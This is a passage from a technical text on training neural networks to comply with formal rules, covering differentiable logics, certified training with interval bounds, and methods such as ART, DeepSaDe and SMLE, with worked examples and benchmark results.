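where $\rho$ is a step size. The weight keeps growing as long as the search finds violations. In the dose example, with $\rho=1$ and a starting weight of 0, the successive doses are 12, 11, 10.5 and 10.25. They approach the limit but never quite reach it. Since $V$ is never negative in DL2, the weight can't fall again unless the designer subtracts a small tolerance from $V$. Dual ascent has good convergence guarantees for convex problems, but training a neural network isn't one, so it may oscillate or settle on weights that still violate the rule. It also responds only to violations that the search finds.

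Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, instead set $\lambda$ so that the penalty's gradient is always half as long as that of the prediction loss. This lets both terms influence training without separate tuning for each logic, but it isn't designed to eliminate violations.

### How the logics differ

DL2 is one of many differentiable logics. Several others come from fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) introduces a common language for defining and comparing differentiable logics. In practice, the logics differ mainly in which parts of a rule receive a gradient. In the table, $a$ and $b$ are degrees of truth for the fuzzy logics and losses for the other two.

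| Logic | "$A$ and $B$" | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | $\min(a,b)$ | Only the less true condition receives a gradient |
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$ | The gradient is zero whenever $a+b<1$ |
| Product | $ab$ | The gradient almost vanishes when both conditions are nearly false |
| DL2 | $a+b$ | Both violated conditions receive a gradient, which vanishes once they hold |
| Quantitative linear logic (QLL) | $\tfrac1p\log(e^{pa}+e^{pb})$ | Both conditions always receive some gradient, and the worse one receives more |

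Training with Łukasiewicz logic can get stuck when conditions are far from satisfied. If two conditions each have a truth value of 0.2, their conjunction has the value 0, and a small improvement in either leaves it at 0.

Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no logic's "and" can have all three of these features: improving either condition always improves the whole, repeating a condition changes nothing, and the grouping of three or more conditions doesn't matter. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, used a proof assistant to check which logics have which features. Grouping matters in Varnai and Dimarogonas's own logic, which is based on Signal Temporal Logic (STL), while repetition matters in DL2 and QLL. In DL2, for example, joining a condition to itself with "and" doubles the loss.

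QLL treats numbers up to 0 as satisfied and positive numbers as violated. Its "or" is

$$-\tfrac1p\log(e^{-pa}+e^{-pb}),$$

which approaches the smaller of the two losses as $p$ grows. In the ACAS Xu case where all four gaps are 0.1, each gap now receives a quarter of the gradient, instead of the 0.001 it received with DL2. But with $p=5$ the loss is −0.18, which counts as satisfied although "clear of conflict" still ranks first. The sign of the loss matches the truth of the rule only in the limit of infinite $p$, so a designer should check the original comparisons as well.

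### Lowering the loss without learning the rule

When a rule contains an "or", training can satisfy it through the easiest alternative, which may not be the intended one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, showed this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They removed the labels of all the sixes and added the rule "if the picture turned upside down is a 9, then the picture is a 6". With DL2, the network satisfied the rule on 91.3 percent of the sixes but recognised none of them, because it had learned not to classify the rotated pictures as 9s. Four other existing methods also recognised none.

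The gradients help explain this. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to "9" for the rotated picture, and $q$ the probability that it gives to "6" for the original. One way to write the rule in DL2 is "$p$ is at most 0 or $q$ is at least 1", with the loss $p(1-q)$. A network that has never seen a labelled 6 might start with $p=0.6$ and $q=0.01$. The derivative of the loss is then 0.99 with respect to $p$ and $-0.6$ with respect to $q$, so training pushes $p$ down more strongly than it pushes $q$ up. As $p$ falls, the derivative with respect to $q$ gets even closer to zero.

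Li and colleagues gave each part of the rule a trainable weight and changed how the rule's loss combines with the prediction loss. Their network recognised 97.7 percent of the sixes, and overall accuracy was 98.8 percent, compared with 89.3 percent for DL2.

This shortcut is possible only when the network can influence the rule's premise. The premise of the ACAS Xu rule concerns only the input, so this shortcut is not possible there.

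Some shortcuts result from rules that constrain the network too little. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes a task in which a network sees pairs of handwritten digits but is trained only on their sums, with the four examples 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6. A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets every sum right. The loss is zero, and a verifier would find no violation because the rule holds.

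### Tests on digits and a glider drone

In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) combined differentiable logics with a search over arbitrary boxes of inputs. Their MNIST test required that no output change by more than 0.05 when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by up to 0.3. They checked this rule on random changes and on changes found by gradient search.

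| Training | Accuracy | Rule holds, random changes | Rule holds, gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 85.6% | 0.5% |
| DL2 | 97.0% | 98.1% | 92.4% |
| Fuzzy logic | 86.3% | 99.2% | 92.2% |

The first row shows how misleading random testing can be. The ordinary network passed most of the random tests, but the search found a counterexample near almost every picture.

Their other test used a small network that steers a glider modelled on the flying seed of the Javan cucumber. The network receives six measurements and sets the position of the glider's centre of mass, between 0.181 and 0.193, so that the glider descends in a straight line. Each of four separate training runs added one rule. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) as a share of the output range.

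| Rule | Error, ordinary | Error, DL2 | Rule holds under search, ordinary | Rule holds under search, DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line, pitch down | 3.0% | 5.5% | 34.4% | 98.4% |
| Near the line at a suitable angle, stay in the middle range | 3.0% | 8.6% | 0% | 95.3% |
| Just above the line, fast and pitching down quickly, pitch up | 3.0% | 10.2% | 0% | 95.3% |
| Near the line, change the output only gradually | 3.0% | 15.4% | 0% | 71.9% |

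A fuzzy logic did better on the rule about gradual changes, with 93.8 percent compliance, but its error was 18.0 percent. All the compliance figures are multiples of 1/64, which suggests a very small test set. The penalties clearly made violations harder to find, but they substantially reduced precision. Flinkow and colleagues didn't run a verifier in this study, so even 100 percent compliance would not have been a guarantee.

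### Why a loss of zero proves nothing elsewhere

DL2's theorem that the loss is zero exactly when the rule holds applies to each point separately, but training computes the loss only at points the search visits. Suppose a network breaks the earlier rule, that the output must be at most −1 or at least 1, by climbing from −1 to 1 within a thousandth of the input range. Outside that stretch, the output is flat, so the loss has no gradient for the search to follow, whichever logic defines it. The search finds the violation only if it starts inside the stretch. With 80 random starting points, it would miss the violation about 92 percent of the time, and the computed loss would be zero.

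Even at the points visited, the loss rarely reaches zero. In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) argue that DL2's theorem is therefore of little practical use, and that it doesn't explain why lowering the loss should improve compliance. They prove an exact link between the size of the QLL loss and a graded measure of satisfaction. However, their theorem covers only rules without "for every input", so checking the whole region is still necessary.

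### Training on a formula and then verifying it

A verifier can do that check after training, but the penalty and the verifier must use the same property. Translating the property by hand for each can introduce mistakes. Affeldt and colleagues describe a language called Vehicle that lets the designer write the property once and translates it into both a loss and a query for a verifier.

Flinkow and colleagues (2026) followed this workflow with QLL and other logics. They trained small image networks on a formula, then used Vehicle and the verifier Marabou to check the same formula around a random sample of test images. They used the digits and clothing pictures, as well as their own photographs of dice. The table gives the percentage of images for which Marabou proved the formula, averaged over five training runs.

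| Rule and largest change per pixel | Ordinary | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: the right class scores highest (0.2) | 0 | 10.4 | 0 | 46.0 |
| Digits: the right class scores at least 0.7 (0.1) | 2.0 | 24.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| Clothing: no footwear class outscores the right garment, or vice versa (0.1) | 19.0 | 31.0 | 25.8 | 87.2 |
| Dice: exactly one of each pair of opposite faces is visible (4/255) | 6.2 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 14.7 |

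QLL lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points compared with ordinary training. It had the best results overall, but it wasn't substantially better on every rule. It tied with STL on the rule about a minimum score, and the two were almost equal on a simpler dice rule at their best settings (82.9 and 82.4 percent). The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 23.2 for the figure of 46.0 percent.

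DL2 may have been at a disadvantage in this study. The search for violations works by increasing the loss of the rule itself, but DL2's loss gives no direction to search in from a point that already satisfies the rule. Fischer and colleagues searched with the negated rule instead.

The study also shows that testing a network with the search used in its training can greatly overstate how often it satisfies a rule. For networks trained with Gödel logic, a search based on the same logic found no violation of the rule that the right digit scores highest on 94.7 percent of images. A search based on QLL found violations on all but 0.3 percent, and Marabou could not prove the rule for any image. The Gödel search had mostly failed to find counterexamples that existed. For networks trained with QLL, the QLL search was also the training search. It found no violation on 67.7 percent of images, but Marabou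 proved the rule for only 46.0 percent.

### When the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time

If the verifier finds a counterexample, the designer can add that input to the training data, raise the penalty weight and train again. This cycle is not guaranteed to end, because each round of training can change the network's outputs across the whole input space and create new violations. The designer may also find that the rule itself needs correcting, as with the second ACAS Xu property.

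A timeout neither proves nor refutes the rule. Flinkow and colleagues allowed 30 seconds per image, and with QLL the check on the highest-scoring digit timed out on 30.0 percent of images. Some of these were probably violations, because the verifier, Marabou, found counterexamples for 24 percent of its sample, while the gradient search found them for about 32 percent of the full test set. Running a gradient search alongside the verifier can therefore reveal violations in some of the cases that time out, but it can't prove that the rule holds.

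More time may settle others, although verification in this study already took almost nine days, compared with less than four for training. The designer can also choose a weaker property. When Flinkow and colleagues halved the permitted change per pixel to 0.1, Marabou proved the rule for 88.2 percent of images, and only 0.8 percent timed out. Alternatively, the designer can compute the penalty from sound bounds on the outputs instead of from points found by a search, so that training optimises for something a verifier can confirm.

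## The case for training until a verifier finds no violation

A search can miss the worst violation, so a penalty based on a search may be too low. Sound bounds on the outputs may overestimate the worst violation but never underestimate it, so if training brings that estimate down to zero, no counterexample exists in the region.

The proof then applies to the weights themselves. As with weight repair, the designer can publish the weights with the guarantee, although further training can undo it. Anyone who receives the weights can repeat the check, and predictions take no longer than those of an ordinary network.

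Training on bounds can also make the final check much faster. The original ACAS Xu networks, which were trained without regard to verification, remain a standard benchmark for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists 186 queries about them and notes that the original checks took from seconds to days and that some never finished.

### Interval bound propagation

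The simplest sound bounds come from interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces each number in the network by an interval that is certain to contain it, and works through the layers with these rules:

$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\;b+d],\qquad -[a,b]=[-b,-a],\qquad \mathrm{relu}([a,b])=[\mathrm{relu}(a),\mathrm{relu}(b)].$$

A positive weight multiplies both ends of an interval, and a negative weight also swaps them.

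A network that computes $y=\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(x)$ for $x$ in $[0,1]$ always outputs 0. IBP gives each neuron the interval $[0,1]$, and subtracting one interval from the other gives $[-1,1]$. The bounds are loose because IBP allows one neuron to be 0 while the other is 1, although the two are always equal.

Splitting the input range tightens the bounds. For $x$ in $[0,0.5]$, the bounds are $[0,0.5]-[0,0.5]=[-0.5,0.5]$, and they are the same for $x$ in $[0.5,1]$. With $n$ equal pieces, the bounds are $\pm1/n$. Four pieces are enough to prove that the output never exceeds 0.3, but no finite number is enough to prove that it never exceeds 0.

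Training can tighten the bounds too. If both neurons have an outgoing weight of size $w$, the network computes $w\,\mathrm{relu}(x)-w\,\mathrm{relu}(x)$ and the bounds are $[-w,w]$. Gradient descent on the upper bound lowers $w$, which makes it easier to prove that the network complies without changing any of its outputs. Gradient descent works here because the bounds are computed with the same additions, multiplications and ReLUs as the network, so they have gradients with respect to the weights.

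### ART: bounds, splitting and training together

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *ART*, combine splitting with training. They illustrate the method with a small network for a car. Its inputs are the speed $v$ at which an object approaches and the object's direction $\theta$, and it computes

$$q_1=\mathrm{relu}(v+0.5\,\theta),\quad q_2=\mathrm{relu}(v-\theta),\quad \text{report}=q_1-q_2,\quad \text{ignore}=0.5\,q_1+q_2.$$

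The property is that "report" must score higher than "ignore" whenever the object is ahead and not moving away, meaning that $v$ is in $[0,5]$ and $\theta$ is in $[0.5,2.5]$.

IBP gives $[-4.25,6.25]$ for "report" and $[0.125,7.625]$ for "ignore". In the worst case, with "report" at its lowest score and "ignore" at its highest, "ignore" leads by $7.625+4.25=11.875$. ART's loss is this lead divided by $\sqrt2$, which is the distance from those scores to the nearest tie. The largest lead that any real input produces is 6.375, at $v=5$ and $\theta=0.5$, so almost half of the loss comes from loose bounds. Halving the range of each input gives four regions, with worst-case leads from 3.125 to 9.125.

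The full method works as follows:

1. Compute bounds for every region in the current list, and add up the regions' losses.
2. If the total is zero and the ordinary prediction loss is low enough, stop.
3. Take a gradient step on the weights that lowers the total and the prediction loss together.
4. Pick the regions with the largest losses, and cut each in half along the input that seems to contribute most to its loss.
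5. Return to step 1.

In the car example, the loss reached zero after 11 rounds, with 76 regions.

Lin and colleagues prove that a total of zero implies the property. If a region's loss is zero, every point within its output bounds complies. Those bounds contain every output that the network can produce from the region, so the region has no counterexample. The regions together cover the whole input condition, and hence no counterexample exists at all. (For a strict inequality, the distance is also zero at a tie, so the designer should require a small margin.)

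The experiments used DeepPoly, which gives tighter bounds than IBP, and ran the training both with and without splitting. As before, accuracy on ACAS Xu means agreement with the original networks.

| | Original | ART without splitting | ART with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 non-compliant ACAS Xu networks: share made compliant | 0% | 94.44% | 100% |
| Their mean accuracy | 100% | 94.45% | 96.10% |
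| 9 compliant ACAS Xu networks: share still compliant | 100% | 88.89% | 100% |
| Their mean accuracy | 100% | 94.29% | 96.25% |
| Collision Detection: properties guaranteed | 328 of 500 | 420 of 500 | 481 of 500 |
| Collision Detection: accuracy | 99.87% | 86.3% | 96.83% |

Leino and colleagues report an ACAS Xu accuracy of 94.4 percent for ART, which matches the result of ART's runs without splitting. With splitting, accuracy falls by just under four points instead of almost six.

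The nine networks that already complied with their rules still lost 3.75 points on average. Those rules did not conflict with the labels, so the loss must come from the training. Some of it may be due to the training data, which had only 10,000 samples per network.

Lin and colleagues also trained eight representative networks on the counterexamples that a verifier found. This failed to enforce the properties in most cases and sometimes greatly reduced accuracy. ART took 69 seconds per network on average, compared with 58 seconds without splitting.

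### DeepSaDe: a constraint solver for the last layer

ART has no guarantee until the loss reaches zero. *DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) instead keeps only networks that already satisfy the required properties. It builds on SaDe, their earlier method for training linear models.

At each step, SaDe uses a solver to find new weights for which the property holds for every input, which is a hard condition. The solver also satisfies as many soft conditions as it can, which require the predictions for a batch of examples to fall within various distances of their labels. The new weights must lie in a small box next to the old ones, in the direction that reduces the loss. The weights therefore move in roughly the same direction as in gradient descent, but the model continues to satisfy the property.

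A whole neural network is too complicated for such a solver. Its last layer is linear, however, so DeepSaDe applies the solver there and trains the other layers by gradient descent. To turn the property into a condition on the last layer, it uses IBP to bound the values that can reach that layer from any permitted input. Suppose two hidden neurons always lie between 0 and 1, and the output $w_1h_1+w_2h_2+b$ must never exceed 10. The last layer complies for all such values exactly when

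$$b+\max(0,w_1)+\max(0,w_2)\le 10 .$$

One inequality on the weights now covers infinitely many inputs. It may be stricter than necessary, because the two neurons may never both reach 1.

Some properties, such as a rule about applicants with a low salary, also depend on the original inputs. DeepSaDe copies the relevant inputs straight to the last layer through extra connections, so the solver can include them in its conditions.

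Each round of training has three stages:

1. Try several points along the gradient direction for the last layer, and take the furthest one that complies. If none does, call the solver. If the solver finds nothing either, try again with the signs of the gradient flipped at random.
2. Save the network if it does better on held-back data than the best so far.
3. Update the earlier layers by gradient descent. This can break the property, but the next change to the last layer restores it before the method saves another network.

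Goyal and colleagues tested the method on five tasks. They included training examples that broke the rules, but measured accuracy only where the correct answer followed the rules. They trained the comparison networks with a penalty, except in the digit task, where the comparison was an ordinary network.

| Task | Property | DeepSaDe | Comparison | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household expenses | The total stays below income, and going out takes less than 5% of income | Squared error 38.4 | 30.5 | 28 hours, against 4 minutes |
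| Loans | Refuse applicants with a salary below $5,000 and no credit history | 80.0% right | 80.2% | 7 minutes, against 45 seconds |
| Music genres | A Beatles song is rock or pop | 80.1% right | 82.5% | 1.8 hours, against 1.7 minutes |
| Four handwritten digits | The predicted digits add up to more than 10 | 6.6% entirely right | 23.9% | 63 hours, against 54 minutes |
| Sushi preferences | The predicted ranking is coherent | 11.1% entirely right | 4.1% | 4.9 hours, against 5 minutes |

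The differences on loans and music were not statistically significant. DeepSaDe performed better on sushi because a penalty strong enough to remove the violations overwhelmed the prediction loss. On the digits, however, the guarantee reduced the number of fully correct answers by more than two thirds.

The music task also shows the value of a proof. Networks trained with either of two penalties complied on 99.97 percent of test songs. Yet the verifier Marabou found counterexamples for 42 percent of all songs with one penalty and 29 percent with the other, changing each feature by at most a tenth of its range. DeepSaDe had no such counterexamples. Its guarantee covers only inputs within the ranges that Goyal and colleagues took from the training data.

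### Certified training against small changes to an image

Researchers have studied bound-based training most thoroughly for robustness to image changes of up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a lower bound for the score of the correct class and an upper bound for every other score. If the lower bound is higher than all the upper bounds, the image is certified. Training applies the usual classification loss to these worst-case scores.

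Each certificate covers only the permitted changes to one image, so good bounds on the training images don't guarantee anything about a new one. The main measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network predicts the correct class under every permitted change. Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly.

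Zhang and colleagues introduced CROWN-IBP, one of the early methods, in 2019. It uses intervals for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds to compare the final scores. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still uses it as a test case, with $\varepsilon$ rising from 0 to 8/255 over the first half of training. Gradual schedules are common because the bounds of an untrained network are extremely loose.

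Later methods mix bounds with attacks. A typical loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}},$$

where $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss at the worst image that a gradient search finds. With $\alpha=0$ this is adversarial training, which uses only the attack, and with $\alpha=1$ it is pure IBP training. In between, the loss is no longer a sound bound, so even a loss of zero would not be a proof. The proof comes afterwards from a stronger verifier, which splits the problem into smaller cases.

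The best recent results use a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents CC-Dist, which trains the new network to match the teacher's hidden values. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which trains the new network to match the teacher's output probabilities instead. Each cell in the table gives standard accuracy and then certified accuracy, in percent. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

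| Images and largest change per pixel | Pure IBP | CC-Dist | AD-CERT | Teacher for AD-CERT, standard accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.5 / 93.8 | – | 98.9 / 94.0 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 81.6 / 64.6 | 79.2 / 65.1 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 73.6 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 43.8 / 27.9 | 40.1 / 28.2 | 46.8 |

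The new methods improve substantially on pure IBP for small input changes, but hardly improve certified accuracy for changes of 8/255. Progress at that size has been slow for years. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives 32.04 percent as the best certified accuracy at that time, also from IBP training. SortNet, an architecture without ReLUs whose outputs can't change faster than its inputs, has the highest certified accuracy in Melis and colleagues' comparison, at 40.4 percent, with a standard accuracy of 54.8 percent.

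AD-CERT's published lead over CC-Dist is half a point, too small to settle which method is better. When Melis and colleagues reran CC-Dist in their own setup, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with input changes of 2/255 was 59.8 percent, almost five points below De Palma's figure. Differences in teachers and tuning can therefore change the result by more than AD-CERT's lead.

Adversarial training alone gives higher standard accuracy, but the resulting networks are very hard to verify. De Palma ran a verifier on the first 500 test images of CIFAR-10, with changes of 2/255 and up to ten minutes per image. It certified 1.2 percent of the images for the adversarially trained teacher and 64.4 percent for the network trained with CC-Dist.

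### Needless simplicity

The table also supports the main objection to training on loose bounds. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, pure IBP training gave a standard accuracy 21 points below the teacher's. Interval bounds grow with the size of the weights in every layer, so training on them favours small weights and few interactions between neurons. It also discourages neurons from cancelling each other out, even where this helps the network fit the data.

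A small example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(x-1).$$

For $x$ in $[2,3]$, the output is exactly 1, but IBP gives $[2,3]-[1,2]=[0,2]$. The output is therefore at least 0.5 there, but the bounds do not prove it. Training on these bounds would reduce the weights and flatten the rise, which could worsen the fit elsewhere.

The same function has another form, with two hidden layers:

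$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{relu}\big(1-\mathrm{relu}(x)\big).$$

Here IBP gives exactly 1 on $[2,3]$, and its bounds are exact on every other interval too. So a network can have tight interval bounds without computing a simpler function, if training finds the right weights.

Mixing attacks into training reduces the pressure towards simplicity. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues lowered $\alpha$, the weight on the bounds, in steps from 0.05 to 0.0005. Standard accuracy rose as $\alpha$ fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the bounds had too little influence to keep the network verifiable.

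### What interval bounds can and cannot prove

Baader and colleagues proved that the favourable case above extends to any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For any tolerance $\delta>0$, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box of inputs differ from the true range of $f$ by at most $\delta$ at each end. If $f$ satisfies a limit on its output with a margin greater than $\delta$, a single pass of IBP proves that the network satisfies the limit too. The proof cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds each from small bumps, so the looseness of the bounds can't add up across slices. It shows only that such a network exists. The network could be enormous, and training might never find it.

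By contrast, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved a limit on IBP in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. Their example has three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, whose outputs must be negative, positive and negative. The network should give the same sign as each point at every input less than 1 away from it. A simple ReLU network can do this, but IBP can't prove it for any ReLU network.

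This is because the output is continuous and changes from negative to positive at −1 and back to negative at 1, so it is 0 at both points. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two inputs, some interval strictly between them has IBP bounds that include this value. So on some interval inside (−1, 1), the output is always positive but the IBP bounds include 0.

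The two theorems are compatible because the limit depends on the regions touching. If the required distance is 0.99, a gap separates the regions, so the function can keep a fixed margin on each, and Baader and colleagues' theorem guarantees a network that IBP can verify. Splitting also avoids the limit, because on any closed interval inside (−1, 1) the output stays above some positive number, and the bounds become tight enough after finitely many splits.

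Mirman and colleagues suggest that their result explains why certified accuracy lags so far behind standard accuracy. That explanation is weak for image benchmarks, where the permitted changes are usually much smaller than the distances between images of different classes. Difficulty finding good weights is a more likely cause.

However, the number of layers matters. Suppose the points lie 2 apart with alternating signs, and the network must be correct within a distance $\alpha$ of each. Mirman and colleagues prove that IBP can't verify any network with one hidden layer if there are at least $\lceil 2/\alpha\rceil+5$ points. For $\alpha=0.5$, that is nine points.

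### Why tighter bounds do not always train better networks

In certified training for images, tighter bounds have usually led to worse networks than IBP, even though they seem the obvious remedy. To explain this, Melis and colleagues cite Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter bounds can make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

With DeepPoly, a tiny change in the weights can make the loss jump, whereas interval bounds change continuously. Where a neuron's sum $z$ can be positive or negative, DeepPoly replaces the ReLU with straight lines above and below it. The lower line is either 0 or $z$, whichever fits more closely. If $z$ ranges from −1.01 to 1, the lower line is 0. If $z$ ranges from −1 to 1.01, the lower line is $z$, and its lowest value drops from 0 to −1.

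IBP training also changes the network so that its interval bounds become tighter, as in the example with the weight $w$. Melis and colleagues report that training with other bounds does not have this effect. A bound's quality on an ordinary network is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in training.

This may be more a problem of optimisation than of the bounds. De Palma cites evidence that networks trained with tighter bounds can represent more functions, and 2025 work that smooths the loss to make such training easier. ART also succeeded with DeepPoly, although on small networks with few inputs.

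### When training does not reach zero

Leino and colleagues object that nothing ensures ART will reach a loss of zero. It didn't on Collision Detection, where training converged with 19 of the 500 properties still unproven. The partly verified network is still useful because the theorem applies to each region separately. The designer knows which properties and regions are proven, and can concentrate further training or an output corrector on the rest.

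A positive loss may only mean that the bounds are loose, in which case a stronger verifier can finish the proof. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) relies on this in CT-BaB, a method for training controllers for physical systems such as drones. The property is that a measure similar to energy falls at every step from any state in a given region, so the system always settles at its target. Like ART, CT-BaB splits difficult parts of the region during training. It also rewards keeping the whole region large, because otherwise training could satisfy the property by shrinking the region almost to nothing.

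In the hardest test, a drone had to hover using incomplete measurements. After two hours of training, the bounds proved 94 percent of about 20 million small regions, and a verifier completed the proof in 0.8 hours. Without the regions from training, the verifier had not finished after 12 hours. An earlier method that trained on counterexamples took 8.9 hours to verify a region 164 times smaller. Even so, the new region fills only about 0.1 percent of the volume of states under study, compared with 88 percent for a pendulum with a strong motor.

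Splitting becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Halving every input's range gives 32 regions for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but $2^{784}$ for a small image with 784 pixels. Methods such as ART and CT-BaB help by splitting selectively, but Shi and colleagues tested only systems with at most eight inputs. They acknowledge that verification may still fail after training, and that further training may not help if the system has too many dimensions.

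DeepSaDe avoids an unproven result by saving only compliant networks, but it must start from compliant weights, and loose bounds can leave its solver with few useful choices. SMLE addresses the same difficulty by verifying a simpler model in place of the network.

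## Training with a simple bounding model inside the network

Sound bounds are usually computed layer by layer, so they tend to become looser and slower to check as the network grows. SMLE (Safe Machine Learning via Embedded Overapproximation) avoids this by making the bounds part of the network. Francobaldi and Lombardi add two small models that set a lower and an upper limit for every neuron in the last hidden layer, and the network clips values to these limits. A proof then involves only the small models and the output layer, so the other layers can be as large as the task needs.

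### The architecture

An SMLE network processes an input $x$ in four steps:

1. The backbone, which consists of all the layers before the output layer, computes a list of values $z=h(x)$, one for each neuron in the last hidden layer.
2. Two bounding models compute a lower limit $l(x)$ and an upper limit $u(x)$ for each of these values.
3. The network clips each value to its limits, which gives $\bar z=\max(l(x),\min(u(x),z))$.
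4. A linear output layer computes $y=W\bar z+b$.

The limits for an input $x$ form a box $B(x)$, which always contains $\bar z$. The bounding models can be constants, linear functions or small networks, and they train together with the backbone. The gradient of the prediction loss passes to the backbone when a value lies within its limits, and to the limit when clipping changes the value.

The choice of bounding model affects what the network can express. Under the earlier rule, patients under 40 kilograms may receive at most 5 milligrams. Suppose the last hidden layer has one neuron, whose value is the dose. With constant limits, the box is the same for every patient, so nobody can receive more than 5 milligrams. A linear upper limit of one eighth of a milligram per kilogram of body weight is better, because it allows 5 milligrams at 40 kilograms and 10 at 80. But it limits a patient of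 24 kilograms to 3 milligrams and one of 48 kilograms to 6, although the rule requires neither limit.

In the thesis, Francobaldi adds an optional selector for such cases. It checks the input condition and sends inputs that the rule doesn't cover to a second output layer, whose output isn't clipped. The network's output can then jump at the border of the region where the rule applies, as it can with a constraint layer that switches on and off.

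### Checking the box instead of the network

For an SMLE network, the verifier replaces the usual search for a counterexample with a broader question:

$$\text{are there an } x \text{ and a } z\in B(x) \text{ with } Q(x) \text{ and not } R(Wz+b)\,?$$

This check is sound, meaning that if the answer is no, the network has no counterexample. If the network had a counterexample $x$, its clipped value $\bar z$ would lie in $B(x)$, and the pair $(x,\bar z)$ would make the answer yes. This holds even if the bounding models predict the backbone's values incorrectly, because clipping moves any value outside the limits back within them.

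The check is also incomplete, so it can reject a network that complies with the rule. The box may contain a violating point that the backbone never produces for that input, and such an input-point pair is a false counterexample.

The backbone $h$ doesn't appear in the question, so its depth and total size have no effect on the difficulty. What matters is the number of inputs, the width of the last hidden layer and the complexity of the bounding models. For the head-on ACAS Xu rule with linear bounding models, the unknowns would be the five inputs and the values in the last hidden layer. The input ranges, the limits and the four comparisons that make "clear of conflict" rank first are all linear. As long as no lower limit exceeds its upper limit, a single linear program would settle the question, whereas an exact verifier might have to split on many of the 300 ReLU neurons. (Francobaldi and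 Lombardi did not include ACAS Xu in their experiments.)

Like SMLE, DeepSaDe requires the last layer to satisfy the required property for every value in a box. DeepSaDe computes its box by passing intervals through the backbone, so the box may be wider than the backbone's actual range of outputs. SMLE can learn a narrower box, but it then has to clip backbone outputs that fall outside it.

### A worked example

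Suppose the last hidden layer has one neuron, with limits of 0 and 2 for every input. The output layer computes

$$y=0.6z+0.1,$$

and the rule is that $y$ must be at most 1. At $z=2$ the output is 1.3, so the check fails.

The correction changes the weight $w$ and the constant $b$ as little as possible so that $2w+b\le1$. The excess is 0.3, and the nearest compliant pair lies in the direction $(2,1)$, whose squared length is 5. The correction therefore subtracts $0.3/5=0.06$ times that direction:

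$$w=0.6-0.12=0.48,\qquad b=0.1-0.06=0.04.$$

The output is now exactly 1 at $z=2$ and lower everywhere else in the box, so the rule holds for every input.

This correction may have been unnecessary. If the backbone never returns more than 1.2, the highest output before the correction was $0.6\times1.2+0.1=0.82$, which already satisfied the rule, and the correction lowered it to 0.616 for no benefit. The original weights would have passed the check with any upper limit of 1.5 or less, so how much the guarantee changes the network's outputs depends on how closely the box fits the backbone's values.

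### The training algorithm

Francobaldi and Lombardi first project the training labels onto the compliant set, as in data editing. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Take an ordinary gradient step on all the weights, to lower the prediction loss.
2. Search for an input $x$ and a point $z$ in its box that together violate the rule.
3. If the search succeeds, add $z$ to a short list of counterexamples. If the list is full, drop the oldest one.
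4. Change $W$ and $b$ as little as possible so that every point on the list complies.

Once the prediction loss stops improving, a final loop repeats steps 2 to 4 without gradient updates. The loop ends when the search proves that no counterexample is left, or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds, in which case there is no guarantee.

Step 4 is a projection of the weights, but it is much smaller than the general problem because it involves only the output layer and a finite list of points, rather than all the weights and all the inputs.

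Step 2 can use any counterexample, but weak ones slow progress. In the example above, the point $z=1.6$ also violates the rule, with an output of 1.06. Correcting the weights for this point alone gives about $y=0.573z+0.083$, which still returns 1.23 at $z=2$. Correcting them for $z=2$ fixes both points. Step 2 therefore searches for the counterexample that would need the largest shift in the constant $b$. The shift needed is 0.3 at $z=2$ and 0.06 at $z=1.6$.

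### Linear rules

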